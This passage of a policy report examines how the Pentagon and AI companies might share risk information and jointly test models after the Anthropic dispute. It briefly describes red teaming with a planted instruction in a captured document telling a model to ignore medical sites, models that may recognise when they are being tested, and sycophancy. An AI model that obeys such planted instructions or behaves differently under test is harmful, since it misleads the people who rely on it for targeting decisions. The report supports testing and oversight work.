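Lewis expected each company to decide for itself whether to work with the military. Google did so in 2018, when it said it would not renew its Maven contract, and suffered no penalty. Amodei offered the Pentagon a similar exit and help in moving to another supplier, but Hegseth still designated Anthropic.

The Pentagon had a reason to go further than it did with Google, because Claude was also in products that other companies sold to the military, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it from those. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can also exclude a subcontractor. The measures hurt Anthropic much more than losing a contract would have. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic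 estimated that the full set of measures, including the order to contractors that Lin struck down, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

Under the September ruling, a company that limits how the Pentagon can use its products risks being treated as a security threat. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or face the same label. CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

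A company that never signed with the Pentagon could in principle face a designation because one of its customers did, though no court has decided such a case. The 2018 law applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority's reasoning covers Claude when a contractor builds it into the Pentagon's systems. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he did not carry out, went further because it would have taken away the right to refuse.

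The majority would answer that nobody has a right to sell to the military on its own terms, and that the Pentagon objected only to one refusal of one essential clause. That is a fair limit on the ruling. But a penalty for refusing also makes consent harder to interpret. When eight companies agreed in May to put their products on classified networks for "lawful operational use", some may have thought the terms were right, and others may have accepted them to avoid ending up in Anthropic's position. The Pentagon cannot easily tell which companies had which reason, and it would need to know if it wanted to learn what their engineers think about the risks.

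The treatment of the Maduro question could do similar harm on a smaller scale. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about the dangers of these systems. An engineer who has read Michael's memo knows that a colleague's question about an operation became part of the case against a company, and may decide not to ask similar questions.

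## Standing channels for talk

An Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about Claude's part in the Maduro operation, and the Pentagon heard about it second-hand. The company's July 2025 contract provided for technical meetings and joint discussions of risk, which on paper gave it a more direct way to raise the subject. But the two sides were renegotiating that contract, and the official who led the negotiation also judged the company's motives. If companies are to stay free to decline military work, as Lewis wanted, they need a channel for dialogue that still works after they decline.

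### Five choices

A channel is a standing arrangement through which officials and companies exchange information on risk. Five choices largely determine what it can do:

- **Who sits in it.** An engineer can explain why a model drops facts from summaries, but it may take an executive to promise a fix and an officer to say how much the fault matters.
- **What they may see.** People without clearances can discuss a type of failure, but usually not the operation in which it occurred.
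- **Who sets the agenda.** A host who is shopping for software will ask what it can do, and may never get round to how it fails.
- **What goes on the record.** Minutes let someone check a year later whether anybody acted on a warning. They also make people more careful about what they say.
- **Whether it survives a contract dispute.** The two sides have most to explain to each other when they disagree, which is also when they are likeliest to stop talking.

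The table shows these choices for six real or proposed channels. The Defense Innovation Board was a Pentagon-appointed panel of outside advisers. The Enduring Security Framework brought together technology executives and US security agencies to deal with cyber threats.

| Channel | Members | Access | Agenda | Record | In a contract dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board hearings, 2018–19 | Advisers, officials, experts, the public | Mostly public material | The board | Published principles | Independent of any contract |
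| Neuberger's permanent "listening tour" (proposed) | AI companies and the military | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Meant to be permanent |
| Working group announced in March 2026 | AI companies, cloud providers, officials | Not announced | Broad topics only | Not announced | Unknown |
| Exchanges under the July 2025 contracts | The Pentagon and one company at a time | Secret and open briefings | The contract | Confidential | Probably end with the contract |
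| Army exercises, 2025 and 2026 | Executives and Army leaders | An invented crisis | The Army and a nonprofit | Press accounts | Depends on the next invitation |
| Enduring Security Framework, from 2009 | Executives and security agencies | Secret threat briefings | Mainly the agencies | Little at first, later public guides | Independent of any contract |

### Hearings after Maven

Soon after Google announced it would leave Maven, the Defense Innovation Board began a 15-month study of the ethics of military AI, with public hearings at universities including Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had earlier chaired Google. The board published five principles in autumn 2019, and the Pentagon adopted a version of them the following February.

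Google had just left Maven, but Google's Kent Walker and General Shanahan both called the principles a good starting point for ethical cooperation when they appeared together that November, Breaking Defense reported. Shanahan thought the biggest lessons of Maven might be transparency and "a willingness to talk about what each side is trying to achieve". The hearings were a fairly easy test of that willingness, since nobody had to reveal a weakness in a product or an operation.

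The principles have lasted, but the Pentagon alone decides what they mean. It made them the basis of "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and in 2022 it wrote a plan with 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. In January 2026 it stated in a new AI strategy that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Few people who spoke at the 2019 hearings can have expected that meaning, and by 2026 there was no regular forum in which to object to it.

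Anne Neuberger wants a permanent version of what she calls the "listening tour" after Maven. She became the first chief risk officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) shortly after the Snowden leaks, and was later a deputy national security adviser. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), she argues that AI companies do not understand military principles such as proportionality, and that the government lacks the expertise to understand failures such as sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers to please the user.

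Both gaps could lead to serious mistakes. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so an engineer who thinks the law forbids every foreseeable civilian death will misjudge what "lawful use" permits. If an analyst asks a model to confirm that a building is an arms depot, the model may agree because of how the question was worded, and an officer who has never heard of sycophancy may count its answer as a second opinion.

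Neuberger writes that the original tour "successfully built trust". It may have built trust among participants, but most of the AI workers in CSET's survey did not know the principles it produced. She leaves most of the design of a permanent tour open, but she wants companies to inform the military's understanding of its tools while the government makes the decisions. Public hearings could cover sycophancy in general, but analysts' prompts are often secret, so a permanent tour would also need closed sessions.

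### A working group with no recorded meeting

On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from the AI companies, cloud providers, and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected it to be "an important forum for ongoing dialogue" on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. Including operational staff makes sense because they know how troops use the models. The list does not include integrators such as Palantir, which decide much of what an operator sees.

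As of early December, there is no public record that the group has met, though it may have met privately. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, describes the company's work with the Pentagon but does not mention the group, although it was an obvious place to do so. In the principles it released that day, OpenAI promised to help democratic institutions understand AI through contract negotiations, operational work, knowledge sharing and public policy debates, but did not mention a standing forum.

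### Exchanges written into contracts

The July 2025 contracts provide for much more regular contact. According to the documents Biddle obtained, all four contain an information-sharing clause. The Pentagon may brief the companies on missions, threats and plans, and give them data for testing models on military tasks. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, attend technical exchange meetings and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They must also give the Pentagon "risk forecasting" sessions on the dangers of models that they or others may soon release.

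This is close to what Lewis asked for, at least on paper. The contracts show what the parties agreed to do, but not how often they did it. Each contract also connects the Pentagon with only one company, so Google does not hear what OpenAI has learned about a weakness their models share. The terms also differ. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets its engineers work alongside military users, even at combatant commands, and includes a section on "System Oversight" that the government blacked out entirely. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section.

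Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that a company forecasting the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts have contained little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies, and she wants independent assessment instead. Her criticism is a good reason for the Pentagon not to rely on the forecasts, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because a company's engineers will often see a new model's odd behaviour before any outsider can.

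### The Army's exercises

Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, hosted about 15 chief executives at the Army's first AI tabletop exercise in September 2025. That exercise launched a project to supply AI to troops in the field, automate budgeting and manage supply chains. The second exercise brought 14 senior cyber security executives to the Pentagon for half a day on 27 April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Schmidt founded, helped design and moderate it.

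In the scenario, a future enemy in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to identify existing AI tools that would help. They also discussed how to lure and deceive an enemy's AI agents, and which processes could eventually run without people. The focus was on protecting networks rather than attacking with AI, officials said in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points to work on, none of them a specific product. The Army planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

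The exercise was quick and practical, and the outside moderator may have kept it from becoming a sales meeting. But the Army mainly asked how AI could help it, and most of the danger in the scenario came from somebody else's AI. Eubank told reporters that the Army was only beginning to work out "how to defend the AI we're using", which would be a good subject for another exercise. The format would also suit the case of the clinic missing from a summary. Officers, engineers and an integrator could follow the report from the model to the strike and say at each step who would notice the omission.

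Driscoll hosted the first exercise and gave the opening remarks at the second. He left the Pentagon in September 2026 after reported clashes with Hegseth, and two months later OpenAI hired him as a counsellor on national security. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest, as Rogelberg reported in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (2026). Google and Microsoft sent executives to the April exercise, which Driscoll opened as Army secretary, and he now works for their competitor. Companies will be more willing to speak at the next exercise if the Army sets written confidentiality rules that still bind officials after they leave.

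### A precedent from cyber security

The Enduring Security Framework shows that a closed channel can get a specific danger fixed. Officials and chief executives set it up in 2009 to work on security problems that no company or agency could solve alone. NPR reported in 2012 that the government gave executives one-day security clearances for a secret briefing on threats to their products.

One threat concerned the BIOS, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. An attacker who corrupted it could make the machine useless. In a 2012 email to Schmidt that Al Jazeera America later published, NSA director Keith Alexander described an 18-month effort to secure the BIOS in business computers. Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft had done most of the work on the industry side.

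Conditions were favourable because the companies could fix the flaw in their own products, and both they and the agencies wanted it gone. A model's tendency to leave protected sites out of summaries is a similar problem, and the same kind of group could probably deal with it. Such a group would have had much less success with the dispute over mass surveillance, because a briefing on the threat would not have settled who should set the limit.

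Secrecy also hurt the companies. When the emails came out after the Snowden leaks, the companies looked closer to the NSA than many of their customers liked. The group later did some of its work publicly, and from 2022 it published guides on securing the software supply chain.

### The council that stopped meeting

Companies need someone at the Pentagon to talk to. Since May 2021 the Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent group for coordinating its own work on safe and trustworthy AI. A GAO audit found that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news account of the audit, reports that officials at the CDAO, the AI office that runs the council, blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon made its largest commitment to the technology during this gap, when it signed its four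 contracts for frontier models in July 2025.

Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out how other organisations had done it.

The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter setting out its members' roles or how often they should meet. GAO warned that it might lapse again. The White House's AI task force, by contrast, adopted a charter in October 2026 (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

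The CDAO is also short of Responsible AI staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an ethicist, but seven were vacant, and GAO thought the office unlikely to fill them while it restructured. By the CDAO's count, the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The services have their own staff to help oversee these, but the three people in post could hardly have kept up a regular exchange with several AI companies as well. As of April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were incomplete.

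GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one use of AI each. That is too few to represent the department, but some answers are specific enough to act on. A Marine Corps organisation reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force organisation complained of a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. Suppliers could at least begin to address the second complaint if the council met them regularly.

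GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. This may not lead to much change, because GAO's earlier recommendations on cooperation and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out those earlier recommendations.

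### Secrecy and clearances

A company's cleared employee may learn how a model failed in an operation but be unable to tell the colleagues who could retrain it. OpenAI's agreement deals with part of this problem by involving cleared safety and alignment researchers as well as cleared engineers. They can recognise a failure that a military user would miss, but most of the people who build the model will still know nothing about the failure.

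Intelligence agencies already use a format that would help, the "tear line" report, which puts the secret details above a line and a version for wider circulation below it. In the clinic case, the place and the source of the reports would stay above the line. Below it, the company would read that the model tends to omit a protected site if only one of several dozen documents mentions it. Engineers could then try to reproduce the fault with invented reports.

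However, someone has to write the lower-classification version, and the staff of a three-person office will be tempted to put it off. For some failures, any useful description would reveal the operation. Details of those failures would have to stay with the company's cleared staff, who could test fixes on the classified network and tell their colleagues only which change worked.

Companies have secrets too, such as what data they trained a model on. They can share a good deal with officials without handing it to competitors, because the Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for trade secrets. The government cited corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy when it blacked out parts of the 2025 contracts. The Pentagon has to ask for the information, preferably before it buys the model.

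### The law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. The group must have a charter and a balanced membership, give public notice of its meetings, keep minutes, and normally meet in public. One purpose of the act is to stop private interests from quietly shaping policy. The working group that OpenAI announced might fall under the act if its members made joint recommendations.

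Officials cannot safely ignore the act. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, and its members included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission held most of its early meetings in private, and a privacy group sued. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the act applied to the commission.

The Pentagon and AI companies can lawfully talk in private. An agency may close the part of a meeting that deals with classified information or trade secrets. The act also does not cover meetings at which people only exchange facts or give their individual views, so the Pentagon could ask each company what it has seen go wrong, as long as it did not ask the group for a recommendation. The Enduring Security Framework relied on an exemption for the Department of Homeland Security council it worked under, but the department abolished that council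 in March 2025.

Complying with the act may be better than avoiding it. A committee's charter must estimate how often the committee will meet, which is the kind of commitment GAO found missing at the Responsible AI council. Neuberger's permanent tour could be a chartered committee, with open meetings on general questions and closed ones on particular failures. It would take longer to set up than an informal group, and a charter could not protect it from a defence secretary who did not want it. In 2021 a new secretary dismissed the members of the Defense Innovation Board and of most other Pentagon advisory boards.

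### Competition law

AI companies compete for the same contracts, and competition law limits what competitors may agree on. Four companies would run little legal risk by comparing how often their models mistake ambulances for military trucks. But if they then agreed not to sell the Pentagon a model for choosing targets, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott, even if every company acted out of concern for safety.

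The line is awkward because use limits may be where the companies most want to take a common position. OpenAI wrote that several other AI companies generally share its red lines. Each company may adopt the same limit independently, but if they discuss it at a meeting, it could later look as if they agreed on it there.

In cyber security, Congress reduced the risk with a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information on cyber threats. The protection has been unreliable. CNAS noted in March 2026 that Congress had let the authorisation for such sharing lapse twice in five months and had renewed it only for short periods. The protection is also limited to cyber threats. It would suit the group that the White House announced in July, in which AI developers and providers of essential services are to share information on software flaws, according to Claims Journal's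 *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But a model that forgets clinics is not a cyber threat, so companies that shared information about it would have to rely on ordinary competition law.

The simplest remedy is for each company to report to the Pentagon separately. Officials could then warn all of them about a weakness that several models share, without naming the company that reported it. At joint meetings, a written agenda and an antitrust lawyer would keep the discussion away from prices and terms of sale.

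The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, since it lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. But Hegseth threatened to use other powers in the same act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits, so companies may hesitate to ask for that protection.

### Negotiators in charge of the talks

Emil Michael negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that called the company a risk. Fortune (2026) reported that he also contacted OpenAI during the dispute. In February, according to Defense One, he said the Pentagon was talking to all four AI companies to bring them to "the same baseline" because it had signed their contracts "without a lot of specificity". The CDAO and its Responsible AI staff are also part of his organisation, so a company that wants to warn those staff about its model is talking to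 people who work under the official who negotiates its contract.

This discourages frankness on both sides. A company that admits its model is poor at Arabic may lose the sale to a competitor that has not checked. An official who describes a planned use in detail may give the company a reason to demand a limit or a higher price.

One remedy would be for the under secretary for policy to host the safety talks while Michael's organisation kept the contracts. The parties could also agree in writing that officials will not treat a voluntary warning as evidence of bad faith in a contract or supply-chain decision. The Pentagon could still stop using a model after learning of a lethal fault, but it could not punish the company for reporting the fault.

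Separation weakens the host's position, because without a budget it can ask for a repair but cannot insist on one as a model's buyers can. The host would need the authority to send a warning directly to the programme manager who accepts the risk, and to require a written answer. The single point of responsibility for AI risk that Lewis proposes could fill that role, provided the person who holds it does not also negotiate the contract.

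### Talking without Anthropic

Anthropic is not part of the Pentagon's new agreements for its classified networks. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael said this was because the company had not wanted to work with the department in the way the department wanted. Axios named 12 companies that took part in the Army's April exercise. Anthropic was not among them, but two other participants asked to stay anonymous.

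The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but if it also leaves Anthropic out of safety talks, it loses access to useful knowledge. Pentagon users relied on Claude for most of their early classified work with frontier models, and Anthropic's engineers are best placed to explain the mistakes Claude made there. What they learn about new models also matters to the Pentagon, because competitors train theirs in broadly similar ways and may run into the same faults. OpenAI called the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a bad start to cooperation between the government and the AI companies, and asked the Pentagon to offer all the companies the same terms and try to resolve the dispute.

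Other parts of the government still talk to Anthropic. In August it attended the White House's closed talks on vetting new models (Fortune, 2026). In June a presidential memo directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Warnings could reach the Pentagon through these agencies, but again only second-hand.

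On its face, Anthropic's supply-chain designation does not forbid officials to talk to the company. The Pentagon could therefore open a channel to any company that trains frontier models, whether or not it has a contract. This would include Anthropic, as well as a company that had never wanted military work but had noticed something dangerous.

The lawsuits are a more immediate difficulty. While Anthropic's petition is before the full appeals court, lawyers on both sides have good reason to advise their clients not to discuss anything that might become evidence. The talks could begin with faults common to all frontier models that have little to do with the case, such as sycophancy, and leave Claude's past military work until the litigation is over.

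## Testing models together

An engineer can use a standing channel to warn an officer that a model sometimes leaves facts out of its summaries. The officer will want to know how often this happens with military reports, and someone has to run a test to find out.

### Why neither side can test alone

The engineers who trained a model have seen it fail many times, and may know that it leaves out more facts as the number of documents grows, or that it performs worse in Arabic. But they usually don't know what military reports look like or what harm a mistake could do. They might test the model on 20 clean pages of English, while an intelligence headquarters would give it 60 reports full of abbreviations, machine translation and conflicting coordinates.

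Military testers have the reports, and they know that leaving out a clinic matters more than misspelling a name. But on their own, they would have to rediscover each model's weaknesses. They could easily test a model only on short sets of documents, where it does well, and then approve it for long ones.

After the Pentagon signed its four contracts for frontier models in July 2025, a reporter asked how it had vetted them. An official referred to "risk management practices" and declined to say more, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. General Shanahan, by then retired, thought this was a missed opportunity. In his view, confidence in a model comes from both the companies' test results and the government's ability to run its own tests.

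Khlaaf told the same reporter that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by assessors they choose. Joint testing can meet this objection if the company helps the testers decide where to look but does not score the results or decide whether they are good enough.

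### A joint test, step by step

To test the model that left a clinic out of its summary, the two sides begin by describing the mission narrowly. "Summarise up to 60 reports about one building for an analyst who may nominate it as a target" is specific enough to test, whereas "intelligence analysis" is too broad. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) similarly recommends "task-based certifications", which approve a system for particular tasks. The testers should use the whole product as troops will receive it, including the company's filters and the integrator's software.

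Next, the two sides define a failed summary as one that would leave an analyst unaware that the building contains a protected site. They have to agree on whether borderline wording, such as "medical activity possible in the area", passes. They also need a limit on false alarms, because a model that mentioned a possible clinic in every summary would always pass the test but be useless.

Officers then supply real reports, and the testers plant a clinic, school or mosque in some of them. The company suggests variations likely to cause trouble, such as a site that appears once, late in a long document. It may practice on some cases but should never see those used for scoring. Models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), so a good score on familiar questions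 proves little. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) learned to keep spare data for this purpose. In *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), its testers warn colleagues that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" when dividing data between training and testing.

The next step is red teaming, which looks for the conditions in which the model fails badly. An officer playing the enemy might forge a message that the clinic has closed, or hide an instruction to ignore medical sites in a captured document. The company's engineers know which tricks worked on earlier versions. The testers should use the results to decide what to repair, but leave them out of the failure rate for ordinary cases, because the red team chose its cases for being hard.

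The analysts need testing too. The Pentagon wants to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). In a programme on AI for air combat, test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. An analyst might instead trust the AI too much and stop reading the original reports.

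The official who will accept the risk sets a pass mark before anyone sees the results. Once the results are in, that official can approve the model, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as a separate software check against the no-strike list. The company discloses in writing the weaknesses it knows about. The two sides then retest whenever the model, the filters or the mission changes. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, told the Air Force to test AI throughout its life, whereas traditional weapons are tested in separate developmental and operational phases.

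### How many trials it takes

Suppose one in ten sets of reports mentions a protected site, and the official wants the model to omit fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those sites. That limit is one omission per 10,000 summaries, the rate assumed earlier for the clinic.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would therefore have at most a 5% chance of completing about 3,000 trials without a failure, so a model that does this has been shown with 95% confidence to have a rate below 1 in 1,000.

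Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700, because a model at the limit can then pass with either no failures or one. The testers must choose in advance which rule to use. If they planned 3,000 trials but added 1,700 more whenever they saw one failure, a model at the limit would have a nearly 8% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

A strict test also rejects many good models:

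| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

A model twice as good as the official requires would fail the shortest test nearly four times out of five. A company that expects this might prefer a longer test, even though it costs more.

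Five missions need 15,000 trials, and if the company updates its model six times a year, the total is 90,000. At ten minutes of an expert's time per trial, checking them would take 15,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year. Software can do much of the checking for the clinic, because the testers planted it and know what to search for. Judging whether a plan of attack is sound is much harder to automate.

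Even 90,000 trials would be too few to directly test for the outcome that matters most, a wrongful strike. In the earlier example, one summary in a million led to a wrongful strike, and showing a rate that low would take about three million trials. Testers can instead examine each stage separately. If analysts catch all of 300 planted omissions, their miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. But the model's error rate can be multiplied by the analysts' miss rate only if their errors are independent, and a badly translated report could easily cause both to fail.

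### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers take 300 real sets of reports and make ten versions of each by changing names and dates. They have 3,000 cases, but if the model gets either all ten versions of a set right or all ten wrong, they have only 300 independent trials. A clean run then shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, when the official wanted it below 1 in 1,000.

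Military test cases overlap because reports from one war share sources, translators and place names. If the model misreads one translator's abbreviation for "hospital", it will make the same mistake in every report by that translator. Testers can reduce the problem by drawing on more sources, and they should count the sources as well as the cases.

The cases must also resemble those the model will meet in use. Results from one region may be a poor guide to how the model will perform in the next war, and an enemy who learns what the model overlooks will produce more of it. The scoring has to be accurate as well. If the checkers notice only half of the omissions, finding none in 3,000 trials shows only that the true rate is below 1 in 500. More trials of the same kind will also not reveal whether a model recognises tests.

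So 3,000 is closer to a minimum than a guarantee. When a failure could kill people, the military would be unwise to rely on the model's score alone, and the separate check against the no-strike list is worth having even if the model passes.

### What the Commerce Department tests

The most developed joint testing takes place outside the Pentagon, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

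CAISI made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. The agreements allow classified testing, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

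These tests mainly check for dangerous capabilities and security risks, so they would probably not reveal the missing clinic. CAISI also has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the companies, as Georgetown analyst Jessica Ji told ABC17 News.

Its first joint benchmark with Scale AI is still a useful precedent for dividing the work. The government chose the subject, chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, and Scale wrote 600 questions with experts and tested about 30 models. The models answered about half the questions correctly. They also answered most of the questions they had themselves recognised as potentially harmful, which surprised Scale's research lead. Testing with 600 questions can reveal a pattern like this, but even a perfect score would only show that a model's failure rate is below about 1 in 200.

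CAISI's position became less secure in 2026. In May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In June President Trump gave the NSA the decisive role in assessing models' hacking abilities. That month the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, after press reports that officials had told it to stop. The chemistry benchmark came out in October, so some results are still being published. If most results stay secret, companies will find it harder to learn from one another's failures.

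### The Pentagon's harness and OpenAI's engineers

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any company's model, gives it a standard set of tasks and scores the answers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) lists requirements for the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT, including automated red teaming, simulated network failures and a way for experts to compare people, AI and the two together. The harness must also work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

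This would solve much of the mechanical problem, since a harness could make it routine to run 3,000 cases on a new model. The programme also calls for the cases themselves, which are the harder part, and for protection against "gaming" by suppliers. But a harness built to treat all suppliers alike will not test for weaknesses peculiar to one model unless somebody tells the testers about them.

The cleared engineers and safety researchers OpenAI provides under its agreement could do that for its own models. OpenAI describes their role mainly as making sure nobody crosses its red lines, so the Pentagon would have to ask for help with ordinary mistakes too.

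OpenAI also runs and updates the classifiers in its safety stack, which are programs that detect forbidden uses. It won't supply the Pentagon with a model without safeguards. Military testers therefore see the combined behaviour of the model and its filters. This shows them what users will experience, but when a task fails, they may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter caused it. They could learn more by joining CAISI's tests, if OpenAI gives CAISI a version with fewer safeguards.

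### Proposals from CNAS and the Federation of American Scientists

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, proposes that contracts require suppliers to disclose how they designed a system and which parts use AI. Otherwise, testers may miss "hidden AI". Wallin also wants military operators to work alongside developers from early in a programme, when changes are cheapest, and wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors shared simulation tools.

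Wallin also recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures of performance with testers and operators. The Pentagon's AI office took the same view in 2024, when it told its testers that their starting metrics would not be the right ones. Revising measures is sensible, but if an official changes one after a model has failed, the model may pass without having improved. The two sides should therefore make such changes between rounds of testing.

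The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* focuses on purchasing. It proposes requiring suppliers to take part in tests before the Pentagon awards a contract, when it has the most leverage. A Pentagon team would do the red teaming, because outsiders rarely have its classified knowledge of enemy methods. The CDAO would keep the results in a central repository, so that an Army unit could learn from a Navy test. It would also keep testing models after troops began using them.

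The proposal would double a $10 million budget for testing and research. The resulting $20 million would be only 2.5% of the $800 million that the four contracts of July 2025 could be worth, and it would have to cover many more than five missions. The repository is probably the best value in the plan, because the services would not each have to build the same cases.

### Classified data

The most realistic cases are often secret, so most of the engineers who could retrain a model can't examine its mistakes on them. They can use invented reports instead, if those are hard enough. The military can check this by testing the model on both sets on the classified network. If the model omits 5 sites in 3,000 real cases and 6 in 3,000 invented ones, the company can reasonably work with the invented set. If it omits 40 in the real cases, the invented ones lack something important, and the officers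 need to find out what.

Giving the company real reports for training is riskier. Khlaaf warned that if a model is trained on secret data, outsiders may be able to extract that data by studying the model's answers.

### Access to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, set during training that determine how it behaves. Testers who have the weights can run as many trials as their computers allow without the company watching. They can also retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or study its internal activity for signs that it detects when it is being tested. Shanahan said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had shared the weights.

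Companies have strong reasons to refuse to share a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the product and can usually remove its trained refusals. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025, "we do not share our model weights." Claude was running on classified networks beyond Anthropic's control, but this is consistent with the official's statement because a cloud provider can host a model for the military without letting testers open or alter the weights.

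According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), "access" may mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or having a model for security tests. Any of these would do for the clinic test, since the testers only need to send in reports and read the summaries. To investigate whether a model recognises when it is being tested, they would want to look inside it. A reasonable compromise is for government testers to choose those experiments and watch cleared company staff run them in a secure facility.

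Access can also end suddenly. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows exceptions of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements". The Pentagon could use such an exception to keep testing a model it no longer wants to deploy and find out whether the replacement is better.

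Anyone can download open-weight models, so the Pentagon can test them without the maker's permission. But the maker's engineers may not be available to explain the results, and the White House has left these models out of its voluntary programme for testing new models before release.

### Frequent updates

An update can fix one fault and introduce another, so old test results may not apply to a new version. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, which multiplies the testing required. If three models were each updated six times a year and used for five missions, testing them would take 270,000 trials a year, or 3,000 per mission for each update.

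Testers can run smaller tests for smaller changes. For a small adjustment to a filter, they might run 300 cases, including every case that an earlier version failed. That would catch a serious deterioration, but not a rise in omissions from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A newly trained model would need the full test. Testers can reuse cases as long as the company has not seen them, and the military can keep using the old version until the new one passes.

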